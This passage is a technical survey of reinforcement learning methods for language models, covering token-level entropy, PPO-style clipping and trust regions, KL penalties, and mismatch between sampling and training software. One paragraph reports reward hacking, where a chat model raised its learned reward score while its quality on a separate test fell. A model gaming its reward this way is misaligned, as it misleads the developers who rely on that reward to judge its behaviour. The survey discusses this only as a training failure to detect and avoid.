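Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, replace the vocabulary with a small set of learned codes. LAMDA-RL's *Llama-3.1-CoLA*, the version that the researchers released, has 64. The method, CoLA, uses three networks:

- An inverse dynamics model reads some text and the token that follows, and assigns a code to that step.
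- A language world model, built from Llama-3.1-8B, learns to predict the next token from the text and the code.
- A policy model learns to choose the code from the text alone.

Reinforcement learning then trains only the policy model. Each code still produces one token, so the horizon doesn't get shorter. The world model always outputs its most likely token, so with 64 codes the policy can reach at most 64 different tokens at any position. If no code leads to the required token, training the policy alone can't make that token reachable.

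On a set of maths problems, CoLA scored 41.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 42.4% after reinforcement learning, while the baseline scored 36.0% and 38.2%. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points to CoLA and 2.2 to the baseline, so this comparison isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning works better with a smaller action space. CoLA also adds a policy network of 2 billion parameters and needed further pre-training on 200 billion tokens. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) is a follow-up for models that also read images. It adds text-only data because there is too little paired image and text data to learn a set of codes with good coverage.

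### Training only where the policy was uncertain

Developers can also discard part of the gradient without changing the choices available to the policy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at over a million positions in reasoning by Qwen3-8B. More than half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. (The five-token policy above has an entropy of 1.46.) High-entropy positions often held words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning could change direction, while low-entropy positions mostly completed words or expressions.

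They then trained on maths with DAPO but used only the gradients from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens clearly reduced accuracy. This fits the earlier gradient calculation, in which a nearly certain token contributes almost nothing, but that calculation doesn't explain why dropping those tokens would improve the larger models. The researchers suggest that dropping them preserves exploration. Responses from the 32-billion-parameter model also became 24% longer, which may account for some of its gain.

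Later experiments weaken the case for selecting tokens by uncertainty. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4% accuracy across four benchmarks when trained on all tokens, 34.4% with only the most uncertain 20% and 33.7% with a random 20%. Because training on random tokens worked nearly as well, much of the token-level signal seems redundant, and good results from the uncertain tokens don't show that those tokens were especially useful. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, selecting uncertain tokens lowered accuracy from 5.8% to 1.8%. The original study also found almost no benefit at 8 billion parameters, so these results don't contradict its gains at 14 and 32 billion.

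*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the advantage on competition maths but not on problems with images. On the image problems, training on all tokens averaged 57.1%, while training on only the most uncertain 20% averaged 56.5%. A model is often confident about a number or shape it reads from an image, even though the answer depends on that reading. The selected 20% excluded 41% of the tokens most sensitive to changes in the image. Taking this sensitivity into account as well raised the average to 58.8%.

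Focusing on uncertain tokens can also make training less stable. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) points out that uncertain positions often produce low-probability tokens, and emphasising these too much can make the gradient noisier. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found uncertain tokens more often in failed responses than in successful ones, so selecting them may also give failures more weight. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) proposes a gentler option: keeping all tokens but applying different training constraints to the certain and uncertain ones.

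### Entropy collapse

In entropy collapse, the policy's entropy falls until the policy generates nearly the same text every time. If the favoured token at some position rises in probability from 0.9 to 0.999, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples has a different token there falls from 81% to 1.6%. The full vocabulary is still available, but the policy rarely samples the rest of it. Responses within a group also become more similar, so GRPO has fewer differences to compare.

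For a small update of size $\eta$ at one position, the average change in entropy is

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(A_a,u_a),\qquad u_a=\pi_a(\log\pi_a+H),$$

where $A_a$ is the advantage of token $a$. Entropy falls when high advantages go to tokens that the policy already favours. In the five-token example, rewarding A lowers the entropy, while rewarding any of the other four raises it. A pre-trained model's favourite tokens are often right, so successful training naturally removes some variety.

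Losing variety is harmless if training discards only wrong options, but it can discard good ones too. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that training made existing successes easier to sample but, on balance, narrowed the range of successes the model could reach. Some new successes appeared partway through training and later disappeared.

The classical remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading out probability. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* argues against applying it to every token, because most positions in a text should be nearly certain. In its experiments, the model did much better with a higher sampling temperature only at uncertain positions than with one only at the others, where raising the temperature could produce nonsense. The researchers prefer DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, which mainly affects uncertain tokens. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 set a target for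 entropy and adjust the training objective or its coefficients during training.

More entropy isn't always better, however. In the failed run with 2 billion parameters, truncated sampling drove entropy past 0.5 nats by update 17, and accuracy collapsed. Wang, Steeves and Liu prevented this by shifting all the advantages before each update by a constant chosen to cancel the estimated drift. They didn't change the sampler or the probabilities used in training. Entropy ended between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, and accuracy reached 70.4%. If entropy moves quickly in either direction, a developer should therefore check for a sampler mismatch before adding an entropy bonus, which would have made this failure worse.

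### When to keep the full vocabulary

For most single-turn maths, coding and chat, the sensible default is to sample from the full vocabulary at temperature 1 and train on every token. This avoids the truncation error, keeps unlikely tokens available and adds little gradient noise. But the sampler sometimes draws a very poor token, which can spoil a long response.

A mask makes sense when the valid choices are known in advance, as with a fixed data format or a short list of legal moves, or when rare bad tokens ruin too many responses. The training software then has to apply the same mask that was used during generation. Macro actions may be worth testing in preference training with PPO, after trying a higher $\lambda$. Training only on uncertain tokens is a reasonable experiment for text-only maths with models of 14 billion parameters or more, with the same number of randomly chosen tokens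 as a control. Learned codes are hard to justify for an existing language model, because they require a lot of extra pre-training and the maths results don't clearly show that the benefit comes from reinforcement learning.

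## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

Generating responses is slow, so developers usually make several updates from each set of responses (16 in R1-Zero's run). After the first update, the policy has changed, but the responses and their rewards still reflect the old one.

Those old results can be misleading. Suppose a policy can solve a problem by substitution, which succeeds 20% of the time because the policy often makes algebra mistakes, or by factoring, which succeeds 50% of the time. The first update improves the policy's algebra, so substitution would now succeed 80% of the time. But substitution still does worse than factoring in the remaining old responses, so the next updates discourage substitution even though it is now the better method.

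### How small changes compound

In principle, importance ratios correct for this. If the old policy $\mu$ wrote the responses, the software can multiply each reward by the response's probability under the new policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}R(x,y)\right]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)R(x,y)=J(\pi).$$

In the example, the few old responses that combined substitution with correct algebra get a larger weight because the new policy produces them more often.

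Importance weights can grow too large because a response's ratio is the product of its token ratios $\rho_t$, so small changes compound. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, the response's ratio is 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000.

The problem remains when ratios fall on both sides of 1, as real ones do. Suppose each token's ratio is independently equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05. The response ratio then averages exactly 1, but its average square is $1.0025^T$, which is about 12 at 1,000 tokens and 70 billion at 10,000. Dividing the number of responses by this average square gives roughly the effective sample size. For a batch of 512 responses, that is about 42 at 1,000 tokens and far less than one at 10,000, because a few very large weights dominate the average.

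### Replacing the product with a sum

Most methods avoid the product by giving each token only its own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* derives this from the whole-response objective. Write each token ratio as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small. Then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i\delta_j+\cdots$$

Keeping only $1+\sum_t\delta_t$ and taking the gradient gives

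$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

This is REINFORCE with a weight on each token. The weights don't multiply, so they stay manageable at any length.

The approximation drops the products of changes at different tokens. Each remaining term measures the effect of having the new policy choose one token while the old policy writes the rest. In the example, substitution became the better method only because the algebra improved too, and that combined effect is in the dropped terms.

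When every ratio is 1.001, the approximation gives 1.10 for 100 tokens, while the true product is 1.105. For 1,000 tokens it gives 2 instead of 2.7, and for 10,000 it gives 11 instead of 22,000. The gradient is exact when the two policies are identical and becomes less accurate as they diverge.

The same researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how far the policy being trained can move from the one that sampled the responses before training becomes unstable. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths, with 1,024 responses per update. With one update per batch, the policy gradient was the most stable method they tried and needed no clipping, although it still needed ratios to correct for differences between the sampling and training software. With two or four updates per batch, runs without clipping collapsed early.

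### What an improvement bound guarantees

A trust region is a limit on how far the new policy may move from the one that produced the data. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove what such a limit guarantees for language models. They measure movement by total variation, which is the amount of probability that has shifted between tokens:

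$$D(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)|.$$

Let $L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)]$ be the gain that the token-by-token objective predicts. Let $\xi$ be the largest possible size of a reward, $T$ the maximum length and $D_{\max}$ the largest $D(s)$ at any point in any text. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

The penalty is the sum, over all tokens, of a bound on the error from the dropped terms. At token $t$, this bound is the product of $\xi$, the maximum shift at that token ($2D_{\max}$), and the maximum shift in everything that follows ($2(T-t)D_{\max}$). If the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, the new policy is certain to be better.

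With rewards of up to 1, keeping the penalty to 0.1 requires a $D_{\max}$ of about 0.0002 at 1,000 tokens and 0.00002 at 10,000. Qi and colleagues train with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2, which are far too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about their runs.

The worst-case bound is too pessimistic to use directly. $D_{\max}$ covers every possible text, so a large shift after one prefix that the policy almost never writes sets the penalty for all responses. The proof also assumes that every token shifts by the maximum and that every shift does the most damage possible. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that the bound allows an error of 1,677 for 4,096-token responses with small shifts, although the reward can't exceed 1. They derive several tighter bounds, but the best one still allows an error of 4.1 in their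 example.

Qi and colleagues also prove a bound based on average divergence, which counts only the shifts in responses that the old policy actually writes:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L-4\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D(s_t)\Big].$$

Basing the penalty on the average divergence instead of the worst case helps when the shifts are concentrated in a few tokens. If one token in each 1,000-token response shifts by 0.02 and the others don't change, the worst-case penalty is 799 and the average-divergence penalty is 0.08.

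However, this second bound can't guarantee an improvement, because its right-hand side is never positive. The predicted gain $L$ is at most half of the penalty, since $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}|\rho_t-1|$ is twice the expected total variation at token $t$. The bound does limit how much an update can reduce performance, which is a reason to keep total movement small, but it gives no particular threshold.

### PPO clipping and rare tokens

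Trust Region Policy Optimization, PPO's predecessor from 2015, limits divergence directly, but its calculations are hard to scale to large models. PPO replaces them with a test on each sampled token. It maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where the clip function confines the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token's gradient becomes zero once its ratio exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, this happens below 0.8. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so training can bring it back.

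Clipping a token only removes that token's contribution to the gradient. At the first update from a batch, every token's probability ratio is 1 if the inference and training engines agree, so PPO clips nothing and a large step can move a ratio well past the limit. In later updates, gradients from other tokens can move a clipped token's ratio further, because all tokens share the same weights.

PPO's clipping rule also doesn't cap the weight of a token with a negative advantage and a high ratio, as Li and colleagues point out. If the sampling software gave such a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, PPO multiplies its gradient by 900. Within the clipping limits, a rewarded token with a ratio of 1.2 gets 50% more weight than one whose ratio has fallen to 0.8, although the second lags behind. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this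 as a self-reinforcing loop.

PPO's clipping has a more basic fault that large vocabularies expose. Total variation is half the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ over all the tokens that the old policy might draw, but PPO's clipping uses only the ratio for the token that was drawn. Whether an update is clipped therefore depends heavily on how likely that token was.

| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ | Probability moved |
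|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | Clips further increases | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows further decreases | 0.19 |

PPO clips the rare token's update but not the common token's, even though the common token's probability changed 19 times as much in absolute terms. This would matter less in a game with four buttons, because few actions there are as rare as most tokens are at a given position in a text.

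To test whether limiting updates to unlikely tokens slows learning, Qi and colleagues removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. A model with 1.7 billion parameters then learned considerably faster. In the ordinary run, most of the tokens that PPO clipped had a probability below 0.15. In a separate run, the tokens it clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which the researchers consider important for reasoning. But they also included "the" and "a", and common tokens would rank high in any such count.

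### Measuring the shift directly

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for dropping a token's gradient. It drops the gradient only if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

Computing the exact divergence would mean storing tens of thousands of probabilities for every token in every response. Qi and colleagues offer two approximations:

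- The binary version treats the vocabulary as the sampled token and everything else, so total variation becomes $|\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi(y_t\mid s_t)|$.
- The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and combines the rest into a single category.

Both versions can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. For example, the binary version gives zero if the sampled token keeps its probability while two others swap theirs. The two versions performed about equally well. The binary version needs only two probabilities per token, which the software already has.

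With a threshold of 0.15, DPPO blocks further decreases for the common token in the table but allows them for the rare one. At 0.2, which the researchers used in most of their larger experiments, it would allow decreases for both.

Another experiment tested whether training needs a limit at all when learning rates are around $10^{-6}$ and each update changes the weights very little. It used 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Each batch provided the data for four updates. Methods without a limit moved the policy steadily away from the one that generated the samples and collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect scores.

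Very few updates caused the instability. Starting from an unstable method, the researchers blocked only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, even though these updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. When they raised the cutoff to 0.8, training still collapsed. The researchers suggest that strongly penalising a token the model considers likely can damage what it already knows.

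When several updates reuse the same responses, a low learning rate doesn't remove the need to limit how far the policy moves, especially if the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens. But when the Qwen team made one update per batch, its most stable runs had no clipping, so Qi and colleagues' conclusion that a trust region is essential even at very low learning rates is too broad.

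The limit also has to be measured from the right policy. Training software often recomputes the old policy's probabilities instead of using the ones from the sampler. In *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, Li (2025) warns against treating the recomputed policy as the one that wrote the responses. When Qi and colleagues measured DPPO's divergence from recomputed probabilities, a stable run collapsed. The Qwen team clipped relative to recomputed probabilities and still had stable runs, so this choice doesn't always make training unstable. Using the sampler's probabilities also reduces training compute by about 25%.

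In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher than both CISPO and GRPO with a raised upper limit.

### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* raises PPO's upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one at 0.2. With the usual upper limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping, while a token with probability 0.9 has no effective limit because its limit would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, which contributes to entropy collapse.

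The usual higher setting is 0.28, which lets the rare token's probability rise from 0.01 to 0.0128. This small difference adds up over many batches. If each batch raises the probability exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 22 batches at 0.2 and 16 at 0.28. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the higher limit helped preserve entropy during long training.

Qi and colleagues' experiment on rare tokens suggests that removing only one limit solves only half of the problem. Removing just the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best.

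### Keeping every token's gradient

In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company MiniMax found that words such as "However" and "Wait" were rare in the starting model, and that their probability rose sharply after the first update from a batch, so PPO's rule clipped them for the rest of the 16 updates. They report that DAPO's higher limit was less effective with so many updates.

Their method, Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), caps the weight instead of dropping the gradient:

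$$\min(\rho_t,\,c)\;\hat A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The software treats the capped ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient. With a cap of 3, a token whose ratio is 100 gets a weight of 3, whereas PPO would give it a weight of zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance.

In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many updates. The company continued to use CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent methods.

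A cap on weights limits one token's influence on one update. Unlike a trust region, it lets updates keep pushing the token's probability in the same direction, however far it has already moved. This fits the collapses that Qi and colleagues saw with CISPO, both in their small test and with a 30-billion-parameter model. In the small test, training collapsed sooner with the weights capped at 3 than with no cap. They suspect that the cap weakens the signal from rare tokens, much as PPO's clipping does.

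### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token ratios altogether. An importance weight corrects an average over many samples, they argue, but each next-token distribution supplies only one. They also point out that the reward belongs to the whole response. Their method, GSPO, therefore gives every token in a response the same weight:

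$$s=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so if every token has a ratio of 1.001, $s$ is 1.001 at any response length. GSPO clips whole responses, and in the published experiment the limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits can be much closer to 1 than PPO's 0.8 and 1.2 because they apply to an average in which increases and decreases cancel. They still allow the probability of the whole response to change a lot, since an average ratio of 1.0004 makes a 10,000-token response 55 times as likely.

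GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. The Qwen team used it to train its Qwen3 models. It especially helped with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This is because an update can change which part they use and make single-token ratios change sharply.

The new weights may not explain this success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed them from GSPO and kept only the clipping, and the learning curves with and without them mostly overlapped. The theoretical objection to token ratios has also weakened. Five months after GSPO, several of the same researchers published the derivation that justifies these ratios as a first-order approximation, and reported that clipping single tokens worked decently. GSPO also can't drop one bad passage and keep the rest, and *HISPO* (2026)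 criticises it for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit.

### Leaving out whole responses

Li and colleagues go further and discard the whole response if the policy has shifted too far at any of its tokens. They argue that dropping only that token's gradient does not remove the shift, which affects how well the whole response represents the new policy.

Masking whole responses doesn't restore the guarantee either, as the researchers acknowledge. The mask removes nothing if every possible token is within the limit, and the bound no longer applies if some are not. The mask still removes the most extreme updates, and the share of responses it keeps shows how far the policies have separated. The researchers recommend keeping that share above 70%.

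The rule is also biased against long responses. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, the software discards about 10% of responses with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. A limit on the average shift avoids this bias but can miss a single large shift. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, training stayed stable when loose limits on the maximum and average shifts were used together, but not when either was used alone.

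Li's documentation recommends rejecting whole responses when the mismatch is severe or when responses with extreme ratios are probably garbage. One of verl's presets keeps only responses whose total ratio is between 0.5 and 2. A 10,000-token response exceeds the upper limit if each token raises the total ratio by 0.007%.

### How the limits compare

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these rules on the same maths problems, along with its own method, CPPO, which builds on DPPO. CPPO sets a stricter limit at the beginning of a response and relaxes it by 25% towards the end, because earlier shifts can affect more of the text. In a 1,000-token response, a shift at the first token can affect 999 later tokens, while a shift at token 900 can affect only 100. CPPO also tightens the limit when the text so far has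 shifted a lot on average.

The table shows average accuracy on three years of AIME problems. Only the first model had already been post-trained.

| Rule | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 27.9% | 8.9% | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| CISPO | 28.8% | 11.9% | 29.6% | Collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| Masking responses by their largest shift | 25.2% | 9.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
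| Masking responses by their average shift | 26.9% | 11.7% | 28.0% | 49.0% |
| CPPO | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |

CISPO was slightly ahead of DPPO on the three smaller models, so its collapse on the largest is the main reason to prefer DPPO. Mao and colleagues attribute the wide gaps on the 30-billion-parameter model to its longer responses, which could run to 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000. That model also differs in size and architecture, so we can't confirm this from the table. We would at least expect masking by the largest shift to do poorly on longer responses, because it is biased against them.

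CPPO's advantage depends partly on matching each limit to its token's position, since accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the same limits among the tokens. However, they scored each run at its best checkpoint, chosen using the same problems that the table reports, which favours methods whose accuracy varies erratically between checkpoints. The comparison also leaves out GSPO, and one researcher worked on both DPPO and CPPO.

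No single method has become standard. *Regularized Score Centering* (November 2026) still used capped token weights, PPO clipping and masked whole-response weights as its baselines. DPPO's binary test is a sensible first choice for a developer who makes several updates per batch because it is a small change to PPO and did well at every model size. Its results also hardly changed for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2, while GRPO's varied more with its upper limit. A limit may not be necessary with a single update per batch and closely matched software.

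### The penalty for leaving the starting model

All of these limits compare the policy with the one that sampled the current batch. They reset with every batch, so they don't restrict how far the policy moves over many batches. The token whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches stayed within its limit in every batch.

A KL penalty restricts the total distance. It compares the policy with a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and training maximises

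$$J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training could find the best policy for this objective, it would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a pass/fail reward, the best policy under the penalty makes every passing response $e^{1/\beta}$ times more likely, relative to the failing ones, than the starting model does. If the starting model passes 1% of the time, the best policy passes 99.6% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ but only 7% at $\beta=0.5$. The penalty therefore changes the goal of training, whereas a limit on each update is meant only to make training toward that goal safer.

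The penalty mainly protects against a flawed reward. A reward model learns from a limited range of text and becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from that range. When Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model with a learned reward, DPPO raised the reward from 51 to 70 between updates 150 and 450, but the model's scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of chat quality, went down. Keeping each update small didn't prevent this reward hacking. The researchers used the checkpoint from update 150. Stopping early is a reasonable alternative to a penalty when a separate test is available.

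A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need for a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model. The developer may also want the policy to move far from it. *DAPO* and CISPO both omit the penalty, which also saves computing every token's probability under that reference model.

The penalty can't replace a limit on each update. Its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference, so it doesn't restrain the first update. Later, it pulls the policy back only after the policy has moved.

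## Making the sampling and training software agree

Limiting each policy update requires the old policy's probabilities, but the sampling and training software can compute different values for them even with identical weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. It makes training off-policy before any weight has changed, and in several experiments it was enough to ruin a run.

### How rounding changes a probability

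Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers use to train language models, has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Suppose the software adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 and rounds after every step. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.003 down to 1 twice, and the total is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

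Chips usually keep running sums in a higher-precision format and round only the result, so such errors are rarer than this example suggests. But a model does billions of additions per token, and errors in each layer carry into the next. If the software stores logits in BF16, a logit near 20 can only change in steps of 0.125, and one step changes the token's odds by about 13%.

The order of addition differs because each program uses routines tuned for its own job. The order can also depend on the batch. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the batch size changes as requests enter and leave the sampling software, which can make the software switch to a different routine for the same calculation. A token's probability may then depend on which other responses the software was generating at that moment.

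Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but some are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a maths solution by Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the sampling software's most likely token was "that", but the training software, with the same weights, assigned a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line.

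### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores the experts (separate blocks of the network) at each layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last of these places, a rounding error can change which of them processes the token.

Ma and colleagues generated about 20 million tokens with Qwen3-30B-A3B and ran them through the training software. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the sampling and training probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, which uses its whole network for every token. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

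The swaps also misdirect the update. In an example from RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, the sampler sends a token to experts 2 and 7, but the trainer sends it to 2 and 8. Training then adjusts expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, instead of expert 7, which did.

Routing may not fully explain the mismatch. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities that the sampling and training programs computed for likely tokens. Differences above 0.5 made up 0.003% of the total in a dense model and 9.9% in a mixture-of-experts model. At positions where both programs used the same experts in every layer, the figure was still 4.5%. Routing differences at earlier tokens may have caused some of this, but the measurements can't isolate that effect.

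### The discovery in 2025

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the problem in an online article that August. They compared vLLM, a popular program for generating text, with FSDP, which handles training, and found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave a probability of 0.

The gradient is then wrong, as it is with a truncated sampler, because the responses come from the sampler's version of the policy, $\mu$, while training adjusts the trainer's version, $\pi$.

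Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},\,C\right),$$

with both probabilities computed from the weights that generated the response. The cap $C$, often 2, stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the update. Several training libraries, verl among them, added the method within weeks.

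### A run without any mismatch

A run can also collapse because of a poor learning rate or reward hacking, so the cleanest test removes the mismatch and changes nothing else. The VeXact sampling engine makes this possible by using the trainer's own model code and adding numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size, so its log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

The VeXact researchers first compared it with vLLM using REINFORCE and one update per batch, so neither clipping nor reused samples could explain a difference between the runs. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition maths. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable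 with VeXact.

They then trained the small model with GRPO and four updates per batch, using the 1,460 solvable problems from the DPPO experiments. With VeXact the training reward stayed around 0.93. The vLLM runs failed in different ways, depending on where the old probabilities in the importance ratio came from:

- When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665.
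- When the software used the sampler's own values, the reward fell to about 0.4 without collapsing completely.

VeXact was also more stable with two other random seeds, another set of maths problems and a small Llama model. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can destabilise training, at least in maths. The 30-billion-parameter result is less certain because it comes from only one run per engine.

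### Why neither set of old probabilities is enough

Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.40. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the first importance ratio is 0.40/0.40 = 1. The software then treats the response as if the trainer's version of the policy had generated it and doesn't correct for the difference. In the experiment, this distorted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones.

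Recomputing probabilities with the trainer also hides the problem from common monitoring. Two standard estimates of KL divergence average $-\log r$ or $r-1-\log r$ over tokens, where $r$ is the importance ratio. In the run with recomputed probabilities, both stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling, because $r$ compared two of the trainer's own probabilities and so contained no information about the sampler.

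With the sampler's value the ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. This is the right comparison, although the ratio is already at PPO's usual lower limit before training has changed anything. A problem remains because the gradient changes the trainer's probability for the token, and the sampler's probability may not change with it. For tokens from the first ten steps of a run on school maths problems, 17.3% of the log-probabilities had moved in the opposite direction to their advantage after an update, compared with none when VeXact was used. The update was therefore partly misdirected from the start, but ten early steps on an easy dataset can't prove that such errors caused the later decline.

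*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "deployment gap" that remains even when the gradient is corrected perfectly. The correction improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but users get the policy as the sampling software computes it.

### Matching the computation

Making both programs do the same arithmetic removes both the mismatch and the deployment gap. However, it slows the programs down, because a fixed order of addition rules out some optimisations, and it takes engineering work, because both programs need compatible code for every model and arrangement of chips. RadixArk offers exact matching, but only for some configurations. A repeatable sampler isn't enough, since it can give the same result every time and still differ from the trainer. Matching also doesn't correct for weights that have changed since the model wrote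 the response.

### Using a finer number format

Qi and colleagues propose the much simpler change of replacing BF16 with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range, so the numbers it can represent are eight times closer together. In FP16, the earlier sum comes to 1.0059 in either order.

Developers adopted BF16 because its wide range suits pre-training. FP16 can't represent very small gradients, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Standard training libraries already do this, and switching to FP16 takes a few lines of code.

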